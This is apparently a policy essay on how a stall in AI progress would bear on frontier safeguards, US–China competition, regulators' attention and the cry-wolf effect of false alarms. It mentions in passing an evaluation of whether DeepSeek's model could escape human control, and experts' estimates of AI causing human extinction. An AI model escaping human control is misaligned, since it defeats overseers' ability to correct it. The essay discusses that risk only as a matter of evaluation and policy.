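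All of this assumes that China has stalled too. If American developers stopped improving and Chinese ones didn't, the best models would still be gaining capability, so it would not be a true stall and the competitiveness argument would apply fully. An American government that saw two years without progress at home would therefore need to know what Chinese labs were doing before it concluded that delays were harmless.

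### Price, adoption and exports

If everyone had equally good models, customers would choose mainly by price, convenience and trust. That is already happening to some extent. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* argues that models are becoming a commodity, so the advantage goes to the country that uses them best. It reports that a batch of Chinese models released around Lunar New Year cost about a tenth as much as the leading American ones and came within a few percent of them.

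Mozilla found a smaller difference in September. The best open model scored three points below the closed leader and cost 60% as much. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) describes the fear that such models will destroy the leading labs' profit margins. That fear arose while capability was still rising fast.

Safeguards account for very little of the price difference between American and Chinese models. Suppose an American model costs $10 for some amount of work and a Chinese one costs $6. If filters add 1% to the American price, removing them would save 10 cents, which is 2.5% of the $4 difference. If the Chinese model cost $1 instead, the difference would be $9, and filters would account for about 1% of it. Paperwork would account for even less.

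Filters could still drive some customers away by blocking their work. A virologist or security researcher who keeps getting refusals might well move to an open model. But Moonshot reduced the cyber capabilities of Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026), so a security researcher who switched to it might be disappointed. Mozilla notes that Fable 5's benchmark score includes answers from its weaker fallback model, so the filters may already make it look slightly worse against its rivals.

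Limits on who may use a model are a bigger threat to exports. The administration's Action Plan warned that other countries would turn to America's rivals if America failed to meet foreign demand. Foreign customers learned in June 2026 that the US government could cut off two of Anthropic's models without warning, and a downloaded Chinese model carries no such risk. In a stall, that difference could matter more than a few points on a benchmark. A government worried about losing exports should therefore be most careful about using its emergency powers.

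Published safety frameworks, incident reports and whistleblower rules hardly affect customers. A Brazilian hospital choosing a model won't reject one because its developer had to send California a summary of its internal risks. Some buyers might prefer a supplier that has passed through an independent audit, which Illinois will require. Mozilla lists standard security and medical privacy certifications among the areas where closed models still lead, which suggests that customers value some kinds of oversight.

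Rules on everyday uses of AI, such as Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, could slow adoption much more than frontier safeguards could, so in a stall they would affect competition with China more. Whether or not they are good rules, repealing SB 53 would not remove them.

### What a lead in computing power would be worth

America's lead in computing power would probably outlast its lead in models. Alexander put the computing lead at about ten to one, and Wang puts it at roughly seven to one. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) puts America's share of total computing power at 77% and China's at 12%, a ratio of a little over six to one.

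Parrack (2026), of the research group Forethought, uses a ratio of nine to one in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* The paper examines whether the United States could deliberately slow its AI research without losing to China. Parrack thinks it could, because its lead in computing is worth several years and its lead in research only a few months.

A country can use extra computing power in three ways, according to CNAS (2025), a national security think tank: training the most advanced models, running them for many users, and experimenting with new methods. In a true stall, more training would not produce a better model, but experiments could still make models cheaper. Running models for users would keep most of its value, and a country with nine times the computing power could do about nine times as much of it.

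Parrack estimates that a leading American lab has about 3.5 times the computing power of a Chinese one, but does research only about 1.9 times as fast because researchers can't divide all their work into parallel tasks. In a stall, the faster research would be worth little, but the ninefold advantage he estimates in the number of AI workers would remain.

He also argues that nine is a minimum. If China spent half its computing power on research and America matched that amount, the ratio of what remained for other uses would be:

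(9 − 0.5) ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 17

This calculation counts the matching research only once. If three American labs each matched China's total, the ratio would be 15. In a stall, both countries would have less reason to spend so much on research, and the ratio would move back towards nine. A filter that used 1% of America's computing power would lower a ratio of nine to about 8.9, a change as small as the one Alexander calculated for training costs.

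Parrack considers three objections: that China might pool its computing power when America can't, that export controls might fail, and that America might lose its lead by accident. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* supports the first. It argues that national totals of computing power matter less than whether China can give one lab enough chips to match the Americans, and that China already has enough for a training run on the scale of the leading American ones.

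A stall would weaken the first and third objections. China would need to match the best model only once, and pooling more chips after that would gain it little. America would also have no lead in capability to lose by accident. But if export controls failed, China could run far more AI at home and sell more of it abroad. According to Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, the debate over the controls centers on whether AI will start improving itself. In a stall, officials would instead have to defend the controls as a way to limit how much AI China can use.

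ChinaTalk's *Chinese AI Will Match America's* compares computing power to factory equipment. A company with few production lines can still make an excellent product, but it can't make many, and each one costs more. RAND adds that China's shortage of computing power limits its ability to serve foreign markets. America's larger supply is the best reason to expect it to do well in a stall, though the extra capacity is useful only if customers want it. If the world needed just twice the computing power that China had, most of America's would go unused.

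Open models complicate the comparison because anyone with suitable chips can run them. Cloutier and colleagues report that Fireworks, an American company that hosts open models, processes more than 40 trillion tokens a day. When a customer uses a Chinese model through an American host, the hosting revenue stays in the United States. In a stall, American developers could therefore lose sales to Chinese models while American data centers stayed busy, which would hurt OpenAI and Anthropic far more than the country as a whole.

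### China's own rules

Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, counts more than half a dozen binding national regulations on AI in China, starting with rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. He considers them the most burdensome AI rules any country had over the past four years. These are good reasons to doubt ITIF's claim that Chinese companies face "no comparable burden at home".

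The most important Chinese rule dates from 2023 and covers generative AI offered to the public. A developer must register its model and ask it thousands of questions about sensitive subjects, such as inciting people to subvert the state. The model must answer at least 90% of them "correctly", and the developer must screen its training data in a similar way. SB 53, by contrast, sets no pass mark and requires no approval.

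The Chinese rules held some companies back at first. Sheehan reports that some waited several months for permission to release a model, while others gave up on generative AI and turned to industrial uses. China still largely caught up with the United States, even though its models were already far behind when the regulation took effect and the gap looked likely to grow.

Sheehan concludes that a country can regulate AI and still compete. He attributes China's success mostly to its researchers, engineering and capital. He thinks policy matters much less than these, and does not think the rules caused that success. He also thinks America has since regained some of its advantage because it has more money and computing power.

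This is good evidence against the claim that any serious regulation would make a country lose the AI race. But it can't rule out that Chinese companies would have caught up sooner without regulation. The tests also mainly protect the government's control of information, and asking a model thousands of political questions may be easier than testing whether it can help someone build a weapon.

Sheehan also thinks that Chinese regulators became more reasonable with practice. They issued narrow rules quickly, revised them often and left many details to technical standards that companies helped write. After years of meetings with developers, they understood the technology much better and enforced the rules more smoothly. If AI progress stalled, regulators in either country would have more time to learn, and the models would change less in the meantime.

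Chinese companies have done less about catastrophic risk. Thorbecke cites an analysis of 857 model releases between 2021 and September 2026, which found that only 3.6% came with a published safety report. She adds that this is changing. Tencent published an 81-page report with independent tests of its Hy4 model, and DeepSeek hired outsiders to assess whether its V4 Pro could escape human control.

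Chinese officials have also announced plans for a broader AI law, and their latest safety framework covers the danger of losing control of AI. If these plans lead to binding duties, American companies will have less reason to complain that only they bear such costs. But Chinese officials might well drop the plans if AI progress stalled, since new models would no longer make the danger look more urgent.

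### Who gains from talk of a race

The AI Now Institute, which studies the power of large technology companies, argued in 2023 that these companies use the race with China to resist regulation. Its best example is a photograph of Mark Zuckerberg's notes for a congressional hearing, which included a warning that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies. In 2021 the lobby group CCIA claimed that several competition bills would threaten national security, and a group of former security officials made a similar claim in a letter to Congress. Politico found that all twelve signatories had ties to organizations funded by or linked to big technology companies.

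AI Now also notes that China was enforcing its own competition laws against Alibaba and Tencent at the time. This makes the lobbying look opportunistic but doesn't prove the argument wrong, because a company can profit from a true claim. The examples also concern competition and privacy law. The large companies have not all taken the same side on frontier safeguards, since OpenAI and Anthropic supported the Illinois audits.

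Chinese critics make nearly the opposite charge. Like David Sacks, they accuse American companies of using talk of safety against their rivals. Global Times' *US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown actually pose real risks* (2026) quotes a Beijing analyst, Zhang Xiaorong, who thinks the leaders want to turn "short-term tech leads into lasting institutional barriers". The newspaper notes that Amodei published an essay calling for slower progress one day after reports that Anthropic planned to raise $100 billion on the stock market.

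Global Times is a state newspaper with its own reasons to defend Chinese companies. It also reports that Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, so any barriers have not yet worked very well.

The Chinese charge would become more plausible in a stall. A company that can no longer stay ahead by building better models has more to gain from rules that keep rivals out. For instance, it might ask the government to ban Chinese open models on safety grounds. Mozilla reports that Washington considered a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it, and Global Times says that nearly 200 Silicon Valley companies opposed possible restrictions. A ban would make American businesses pay more for AI, and in a stall they would not get better models in return.

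### Evidence that customers leave because of safeguards

In a stall, safeguards would cost the United States business only if a filter, an access limit or a delay led some customers to choose a Chinese model. Nobody appears to have shown that this happens on any scale. The available figures show that Chinese models are popular, but not why customers choose them.

OpenRouter, a service that sends developers' requests to many models, has some of the best public data on which models developers use. In August 2026, seven of the ten models that processed the most text there were Chinese, according to Mozilla. But developers who use such a service can compare prices easily, so they are probably more willing to switch than most businesses. DeepSeek also overtook Google that month, after Google had received the most requests for 51 weeks. The models the government withdrew in June were not Google's,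 so DeepSeek's lower price is a likelier explanation than the withdrawal.

Mozilla also surveyed about 1,400 developers and asked those who had stopped using open models why. They mostly cited problems with running the models. A survey of people who had stopped using closed models would be more useful here, if it asked them to choose between price, privacy, refusals and fear of losing access as their reason. Many developers could compare open and closed models from experience, since half of those Mozilla surveyed already use both.

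Anthropic could test the effect of filters with its own records. It loosened its biology filter in August, two months after Fable 5's launch. If biologists used the model less than other customers before the change and returned afterwards, the filter was driving them away. Anthropic would still need to find out what they used in the meantime, because a biologist who switched to Google would still be using an American model.

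The June withdrawal could also help test the competitiveness argument. Researchers could compare Anthropic's foreign customers with similar OpenAI customers and see whether more of Anthropic's had moved to Chinese models by the end of the year. If more had, and they said they feared another withdrawal, that would be the first solid evidence for the argument from a frontier safeguard. It would count against sudden export controls but would not be a reason to change SB 53.

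## Whether preparing for catastrophe takes regulators away from present harms

Safeguards take officials' time as well as companies' money. An engineer who spends a year testing whether a model could help someone make nerve gas can't spend that year testing whether a hiring program rejects disabled applicants. Some critics consider this the main drawback of preparing for catastrophe. A true stall would strengthen their case, because governments would have prepared for models that were never built while existing ones still caused a lot of harm.

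### Critics who want more regulation

Many of these critics want stricter rules on AI, but for harms that already occur, such as biased decisions, fraud, deepfake pornography, damage to children and lost jobs. The journal Nature made this argument in a 2023 editorial urging people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar*, an article about how the public debates risk, quotes the editorial alongside a Washington Post piece from the following week, in which critics complained of an obsession with "one kind of catastrophe to the exclusion of many others".

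Some critics add that talk of extinction benefits technology companies, presumably because rules about future models don't restrict today's products. That suspicion fits OpenAI and Anthropic less well, since both supported audits in Illinois that also apply to their current models.

The complaint came up again in September 2026, after the Hugging Face break-in and the public resignation of a worried Anthropic researcher. In *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, Sinha (2026) wrote that safety concerns had "completely hijacked" that month's public and policy conversations about AI. By Sinha's count, this has happened at least once a year since 2023, when an open letter called for a pause on giant AI experiments. If each episode lasts a month, regulators still have most of the year for other work. But even a month can matter a lot if it comes at the right time, because legislators often write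 laws in response to whatever has just alarmed people.

### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also want governments to pay attention to other things, for different reasons. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, they argue that people should treat AI as a tool that spreads through society, rather than as a separate species that may become superintelligent. Calling AI "normal" doesn't imply that it is unimportant, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies.

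Narayanan and Kapoor's view that AI is a normal technology does not depend on a stall. Some people warmed to it after GPT-5 disappointed them in August 2025. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) warned these new sympathizers that they might have misunderstood it. In their latest statement, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect capabilities to keep improving quickly. They argue that the slow pace of change in people and organizations will limit the speed of AI's effects more than the technology does.

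They also expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they want a range of defenses rather than relying on making models safe or keeping them out of the wrong hands. They think the most neglected defense is resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. A hospital that can keep treating patients after a cyberattack is better off whether the attacker used the newest model or a five-year-old one. Their advice would therefore change little in a true stall, though they don't expect one.

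Kapoor and colleagues still want someone to monitor frontier AI. Because they take the possibility of self-improvement seriously, they have started a research organization, STABL, which plans to test regularly whether AI can do open-ended AI research. They also disagree with people who want to protect existing jobs and institutions from change, citing resistance to self-driving cars, which they say are safer than human drivers. If a stall freed some officials for other work, Kapoor and colleagues might want them to approve such cars faster, while a critic worried about labor might want them to protect drivers' jobs.

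### How much money and staff are at stake

The best-documented agency is Britain's AI Security Institute. DSIT, the government department responsible for it, gave it £66 million for 2025/26 and planned £60 million a year after that until 2029/30 (DSIT 2025). In October 2026 the government announced another £120 million, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026). If the institute spends that evenly over four years, it will raise its budget to £90 million a year. The institute says it has more than 100 technical staff, besides teams for policy, operations and strategy.

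The American center is much smaller. Congress gave it up to $10 million for fiscal 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). A bill that the House Science Committee approved in June would authorize $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called that "insufficient" and offered an amendment for $100 million, but withdrew it because nobody yet knew how much the center needed. He also tried and failed to remove a cap on how many technical experts the center could hire.

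The center has other problems. It is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, and its staff have been reporting informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) calls the center "tiny" and says it has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research.

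Current figures for the EU AI Office's safety unit are hard to find. They would be useful because the office enforces binding duties and so probably competes with other regulators for lawyers and investigators.

The known budgets are small by government standards. The British institute's planned £240 million over four years is about 0.4% of DSIT's research budget for the same period. If an American official costs $250,000 a year with overheads, closing the center would free $10 million, enough to hire 40 fraud investigators, or fewer than one per state. The attention argument is therefore weak if it is about money, but stronger if it is about people who know how to test AI models, since governments have few of them, or about legislators' time.

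The British announcement looks more favorable to the critics. It included £165 million for biosecurity and £120 million for the institute, but only £10 million a year for research on how AI will change jobs. Over four years, biosecurity and the institute would receive about seven times as much as the jobs research. However, much of the biosecurity money is for detecting biological threats and developing medical countermeasures, which would be useful in a natural epidemic. The comparison also does not show that the jobs research would have received more if the institute had received less.

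Most state AI laws address subjects other than frontier risk. CCIA's July 2025 count listed 131 state AI laws. Adding California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act brings the total to 133, and those two make up 1.5% of it. The true share is probably a little different, because states passed other AI laws after July and a few of the 131 may touch on frontier risk. Nobody appears to have published the same share for the 1,134 bills introduced, or for enforcement. The count also doesn't measure how much of legislators' time each law took.

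### The survey experiments on distraction

The only direct test of the distraction claim concerns the public. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) report three online experiments with 10,800 different people. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and another 4,800 Americans in June.

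The researchers assigned people to one of four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with short introductions. One group read about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, another about its immediate harms, and the third about its benefits. The fourth group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in style wouldn't affect the answers. Participants then rated AI's existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. Depending on the experiment, they judged whether AI was capable of causing each outcome, how likely the outcome was within ten years, and how much it would matter.

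The headlines about existential risk raised people's belief that AI could cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, and in the first experiment they raised people's belief that AI could cause such harms by 0.18 points. In every group of the third experiment, people considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

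One result did suggest distraction. In the second experiment, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The difference fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance after correction for the many hypotheses being tested. The third experiment found a small change in the opposite direction, which could easily have been chance. The third experiment deserves more weight because it was larger and its participants rated every outcome, while those in the second rated only one of each kind.

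*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a LessWrong post, cites the study and concludes that the distraction claim "simply is not true". A study of public opinion can't support so broad a conclusion. Hoes rejected the distraction claim just as flatly when she publicized the paper online, but she was more careful in a University of Zurich announcement, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of attention to present problems.

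Agencies could neglect present harms even if every voter cared about them as much as before. A survey respondent can rate both dangers nine out of ten, but an agency head with one vacancy has to choose between a toxicologist and an expert on credit scoring. Five headlines also can't reproduce the effect of several years of news coverage, or of a minister who asks about superintelligence at every meeting.

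Public opinion could still affect agencies indirectly, because legislators want votes, and it would probably favor attention to present harms. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and argue that concern about AI rises when messages are about jobs, relationships or mental health. They say warnings of extinction have not led to sustained public mobilization.

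### What legislatures and agencies have done

Nobody appears to have run an equivalent study of legislatures or agencies. *Attention on existential risk from AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that concern about existential risk probably hasn't distracted from current harms. But the best evidence about governments comes from their own history.

British policymakers focused on present harms first. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) describes how parliamentary committees in 2016 and 2018 concentrated on bias, privacy and the power of large technology companies. The 2018 House of Lords committee thought the real risks of AI were "far more mundane" than superintelligence. In 2022 the government told existing regulators to deal with AI in their own fields and concentrate on serious concerns rather than hypothetical ones.

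ChatGPT came out later that year and made officials more worried about catastrophe. The government responded in 2023 by creating a new institute rather than giving the work to the privacy or financial regulator, so those regulators did not have to drop existing work to make room for it. This is decent evidence against displacement, but the new institute could still have hired engineers whom the other regulators wanted, and ministers had one more AI body to think about.

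The critics can point to February 2025, when the government renamed the institute and announced that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Other regulators remained responsible for bias, but the government's best model testers would not be working on it.

The US House Science Committee dealt with both kinds of risk on the same day in June 2026. Roll Call reports that it approved the bill for the federal testing center, along with bills on tracing the origin of digital content, tracking flaws in AI systems and measuring data centers' use of energy and water. Most passed unanimously. The frontier bill didn't keep the committee from approving the others, though one meeting isn't enough to tell how Congress divides its time over a year.

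A political bargain could weaken protections against present harms more than a shortage of regulators' time would. The draft that Obernolte and Trahan were working on in June combined frontier safety rules with preemption, which could override state protections against those harms. The draft also included provisions for monitoring AI's effects on workers, so it did not ignore present harms altogether. Still, the risk of such a deal is a more concrete objection than the complaint that superintelligence gets too much news coverage.

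Regulators could settle part of the dispute from their own records. A British regulator could count its investigations of AI bias or fraud before and after 2023, and report how many of its technical staff left for the new institute. If investigations fell and the staff who left had all gone to test frontier models, the critics would be right about that regulator. If investigations rose, or fell because of a budget cut, the critics' case would be weaker.

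### What could move to present harms in a stall

Skill in running experiments would be the easiest resource to move to work on present harms. The AI Security Institute has published a large study of how conversational AI persuades people. Researchers who can measure whether a chatbot changes someone's political opinion could also measure whether it talks customers into expensive loans. They would need new participants and scripts but could use much the same methods.

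Security work would transfer well too. The institute has tested how well open-weight models perform at cyberattacks, and found two recent Chinese ones about as capable as closed models released four to seven months earlier. In a stall, these testers could help hospitals and water companies find their security weaknesses. *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026) warns that American critical infrastructure is adopting AI faster than anyone can guard against the risks, and a stall in capability would not stop that adoption.

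An incident reporting system built for catastrophes would only partly work for present harms. The office that runs it already has forms, a secure database and people on call, but it expects few reports and can investigate each one. Complaints about fraud or harm to children could arrive by the thousand, so the office would need a way to sort them. In California, the legislature would first have to widen the legal definition of an incident. The House committee's bill for a voluntary program to track AI flaws might be a better place to start.

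Specialized tools would be much harder to redirect to present harms. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), Scale AI, which makes tests and training data for AI models, worked with the American center on DualChem, a benchmark that helps agencies judge how risky a model is in chemistry. In a stall, officials could still use it on cheaper copies of existing models, but it wouldn't help them find out whether a bank's software discriminates against women. Nor would a toxicologist's expertise, or any plan for containing a model far stronger than today's.

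Few staff would be able to move to other regulators. Suppose that a stall removed the need for 50 of 100 technical staff at the British institute, and that two-thirds of those 50 had skills other regulators could use. That would free about 33 people. If they were split evenly among the regulators for communications, competition, privacy and finance, which already coordinate on digital matters, each would get about eight. They would help a regulator with hardly any engineers, but could not make up for years of weak enforcement.

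The government would not recognize the stall at once, so it would also take some time to move staff. If half of the planned £60 million a year went on preparing for stronger models, and officials took three years to accept that none were coming, the government would waste £90 million. But hiring should get easier. Developers would probably cut staff in a stall, so a privacy regulator that could never match their salaries might be able to recruit some of their engineers.

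Getting access to models would be harder. Developers who now let the British and American agencies test unreleased models might stop cooperating if the engineers running those tests also began collecting evidence for discrimination or fraud cases. The EU AI Office can demand access, but only to enforce the duties that the AI Act places on general-purpose model providers.

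## Whether false alarms weaken later warnings

If AI progress had truly stalled, the people who warned of catastrophe would seem to have raised a false alarm, and officials might take less notice of the next warning. Psychologists call this the cry-wolf effect, after Aesop's fable. An expert who has lost officials' trust may need years to regain it, whereas a regulator can move an engineer to other work within months.

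### The worry among supporters of safeguards

Some of the people who most fear that false alarms will weaken later warnings take AI risk very seriously. In 2023 leading scientists and company heads signed public warnings about extinction, and governments began to respond. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at the University of Cambridge, worried that this success had come too soon. He thought dangerous AI was probably more than ten years away, so AI's benefits and everyday harms would arrive first. He feared that by 2028 the alarm of 2023 might look a bit silly, and that politicians who had spoken up would be embarrassed and harder to persuade again just as the danger became acute.

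The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus makes a similar complaint in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*. He argues that talk of imminent AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do whatever people can) drowned out calmer predictions and made AI companies more powerful than they deserve to be. He still wants much more work on safety, and says even 10 to 20 years would not be a lot of time.

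A true stall weakens one answer to Ó hÉigeartaigh, which is that AI would keep doing impressive things in the meantime, so nobody would laugh at the early warnings. Existing models would still spread through offices and schools and do some harm there, but most people would see years of benefits and no catastrophe. They might well conclude that the warnings had slowed something harmless.

### How many false alarms are worth it

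Katja Grace, who is known for her surveys of AI researchers, thinks people should tolerate many false alarms. In the fable of the boy who cried wolf, if a wolf would do a hundred times as much harm as a needless trip up the hill, up to 99 needless trips are worth making to stop it. An unlikely disaster usually won't happen, even if the person warning of it judged the odds perfectly. Grace would rather people tracked how accurate warners' predictions are than ridiculed them for every danger that failed to appear.

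Grace's sum assumes that the neighbors answer the hundredth alarm as readily as the first. Suppose instead that each false alarm makes 2% of the original neighbors give up for good, and that those who still come prevent a proportionate share of the damage. On a scale where a full turnout takes 1 unit of effort and an unanswered attack does 100 units of damage, the first false alarm wastes 1 unit of effort and adds 2 units of damage when the wolf comes, so the total loss is three times what Grace's sum includes.

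The table shows how many false alarms the village can answer before a real attack and still gain more than it loses. The only burden it includes is the effort of the neighbors who turn out.

| Neighbors who give up after each false alarm | False alarms worth answering | Neighbors who still come for the real attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99 | 100% |
| 0.5% | 75 | 62.5% |
| 2% | 37 | 26% |
| 5% | 17 | 15% |

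Grace is still right that one false alarm, or even ten, can be worth accepting. But how many are worth accepting depends on how quickly people stop listening to warnings, which she leaves out.

How many false alarms people will tolerate also depends on what they stand to lose. The shepherd loses his flock if a real warning is ignored, while his neighbors lose an afternoon to each false alarm. If a neighbor thinks the flock is worth only ten trips, he has good reason to stop coming after nine false alarms. A researcher who fears human extinction may find twenty false alarms acceptable, but a minister who has to defend the spending to voters probably won't.

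In a true stall, the stronger models described in the warnings would never arrive, so the lost trust would matter only for other warnings, which could still be important. Several years into a stall, someone might need to tell hospitals that criminals had a cheap copy of a model that finds software weaknesses, and the warning would help only if the hospitals believed it.

### Warnings about a rising risk

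Scott Alexander makes a different reply in Astral Codex Ten's *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument*. He imagines a doctor who warns a patient that 100 mg of an experimental drug might be unsafe. The patient takes it and is fine. The doctor repeats the warning at 250 mg and 500 mg, and the patient is fine both times. The patient decides the doctor is a fraud, takes 1,000 mg and dies. Each warning was reasonable, because the doctor knew the drug must become toxic at some dose but not which one. Alexander thinks the same reasoning applies to testing AI models as they grow more powerful.

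He accepts that some people who give warnings deserve to lose trust. His example is Penny Panic, an invented pundit who predicts before every election that a Republican victory will end democracy. Nothing makes that outcome more likely with each election, so her failed predictions count against her, unlike the doctor's. They should count more if she was more confident.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, shows how much. Suppose someone starts out undecided between a warner, who sees a fixed yearly chance p of disaster, and a skeptic, who sees none. After n years without a disaster, the chance that the warner is right is:

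(1 − p)ⁿ ÷ [(1 − p)ⁿ + 1]

| Yearly chance of disaster, according to the warner | Trust after 1 quiet year | After 3 | After 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 49.5% | 48.5% | 45% |
| 10% | 47% | 42% | 26% |
| 50% | 33% | 11% | 0.1% |

Two real warnings fall in the milder part of this range. Wennerberg (2026), in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, quotes the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, who saw perhaps a 20% chance that AI would stop people from living normally within a year. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. If Shlegeris's year passed without such a disruption, a person who had been undecided about his view should still give it a 44% chance of being right. If Hubinger's decade passed without catastrophe, the same person should give his view about a 47% chance, taking his figure as exactly 10%. But few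 people do this calculation, and many will remember only that somebody said they might all die.

A true stall would change Alexander's example, because the dose would stop rising. If the patient took 500 mg every day for years and stayed healthy, that would be good evidence that 500 mg was safe. A doctor who kept predicting death at that dose would deserve to lose trust, much as Penny does. The danger from existing models could still grow as they became cheaper and more people could misuse them. In a long stall, sensible warnings would therefore focus more on who could get existing models than on what the next model might do.

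### Evidence from sirens and storms

The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz studied the cry-wolf effect in the laboratory by threatening people with painful shocks and then canceling the shocks. Each false alarm made the warnings less credible to them, according to Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms*. The effect is therefore real in a simple setting, where one experimenter controls both the warning and the threat.

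Nautilus also describes a recent online experiment in which people received forecasts for ten seasons and could spend points on protection. People whose forecasts often raised false alarms spent less on protection than those with more accurate forecasts. People whose forecasts often missed disasters spent more, even when no disaster was forecast, which suggests that false reassurance damages trust too.

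Tornadoes provide better evidence about real behavior, because about three-quarters of American tornado warnings are false. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared casualties across the United States from 1986 to 2004. Where the share of false alarms was one standard deviation higher, a tornado was expected to kill 12–29% more people and injure 14–32% more, other things being equal. The study did not observe whether people ignored the warnings, and places with many false alarms may differ in some other way that it did not account for.

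They also found that longer notice of a tornado prevented about as many casualties as false alarms caused. They concluded that the National Weather Service could not reduce casualties just by issuing warnings more or less readily. *Impact of cry wolf effects on social preparedness* simulates flood warnings and similarly supports a threshold that balances false alarms against missed floods. American forecasters have since reduced false alarms, but in exchange they miss more tornadoes and warn people later, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*.

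Surveys of what people did after a warning have produced conflicting results on whether false alarms made them less likely to act. For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (2015), Trainor, Nagele and colleagues telephoned 804 people within a month of a tornado or a warning in their area. People in counties with more false alarms were less likely to protect themselves. The results imply that the odds of someone taking any action were about 18% lower where the share of false alarms was ten percentage points higher.

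The people surveyed didn't seem to know how common false alarms were. About 65% rated them as very rare, at 1 or 2 on a ten-point scale, although more than half of the warnings were false in most of these areas. How common people thought false alarms were did not predict what they did. It should have predicted this if people stop responding because they have lost faith in the warnings. The survey's response rate was also only about 11%, so the link might come from something else about those counties or about the people who answered.

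*Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) found, in four surveys of 4,162 people in the southeastern United States, that a county's actual record of false alarms did not predict whether people took protective action. People who thought false alarms were common were more likely to take shelter. But almost 90% of warnings in the average participant's county were false, and about 30% of participants lived where every warning in the previous five years had been false. Surveys there can't show how people would behave if, say, half the warnings were right.

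Most of the earlier research that Trainor and colleagues reviewed, on hurricanes, floods and tornadoes, found no cry-wolf effect either. False alarms probably make some people less careful, but often not by much, and many people keep responding.

These results may be too reassuring for AI. People in tornado country have seen the damage real tornadoes do, but nobody has seen an AI catastrophe of the kind the 2023 warnings described. A closer comparison is Carnation, a town of about 2,000 people below a large dam in Washington State. According to Nautilus, the siren that warns of a dam failure went off by mistake eight times in four years. Each time, the mayor drove to the evacuation site, but nobody else came. The dam has never failed, so residents have experienced only false alarms.

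Saying how likely a danger is may be more useful than warning less often. PreventionWeb reports on a University of Washington experiment in which false alarms made people less willing to follow weather warnings, and warnings worked best when they included a probability. Lim and colleagues note that in the same research, lowering the false alarm rate made no significant difference. UCL Warning Research Centre's *False alarms and near misses* (2023) adds that openness from the agencies that issue warnings can reduce skepticism.

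### Experts who keep quiet

The cry-wolf effect could also discourage people from giving warnings. Across ten studies with 5,342 participants, Caviola, Coleman and colleagues (2024, *Crying wolf*) found that people hesitate to warn of unlikely disasters because they expect blame if nothing happens. In the first study, 397 Americans imagined being experts who saw a 5% chance of a deadly new virus, and a vaccine against it would cost $10 billion. On a seven-point scale, their willingness to warn society averaged 5.25 if they could stay anonymous and 4.56 if they had to give their names.

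Another study asked 500 AI researchers about warnings in their own field. They worried more about being criticized for warning of an unlikely but severe risk than for warning of a likely but milder one, even though the study described both as equally important to prepare for. The situations were hypothetical, and someone with real evidence of danger might be braver or more timid.

The fear of blame seems well founded. Caviola and colleagues found that people, including judges and lawyers, thought a warning less justified if the disaster did not happen, although the outcome is weak evidence of whether the warning was sensible when someone gave it. Warners received less blame if they had said the risk was unlikely but worth addressing.

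In a true stall, many AI researchers would have watched colleagues lose their reputations, and the next person to find something worrying might say nothing. Some of the safeguards would partly protect against this. An employee filling in a required quarterly report needs little courage to mention a risk, and whistleblower rules protect those who go further. Caviola and colleagues recommend anonymous warning systems for experts, which would cost very little.

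### Two disasters that never came

In early 1976 a new strain of swine flu infected soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey and killed one. Health officials feared a repeat of the 1918 pandemic, and President Gerald Ford announced a plan to vaccinate every American. About 45 million people got the vaccine that autumn. The pandemic never came, and the government stopped the program in December after some recipients developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disorder that can cause paralysis. The vaccine caused roughly one extra case for every 100,000 people vaccinated, or about 450 in all.

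The year-2000 computer problem, or Y2K, also ended quietly. Many old programs stored only the last two digits of the year, so they would have read 2000 as 1900. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs. On 1 January 2000, planes kept flying and banks stayed open, and many people decided the danger had been a myth.

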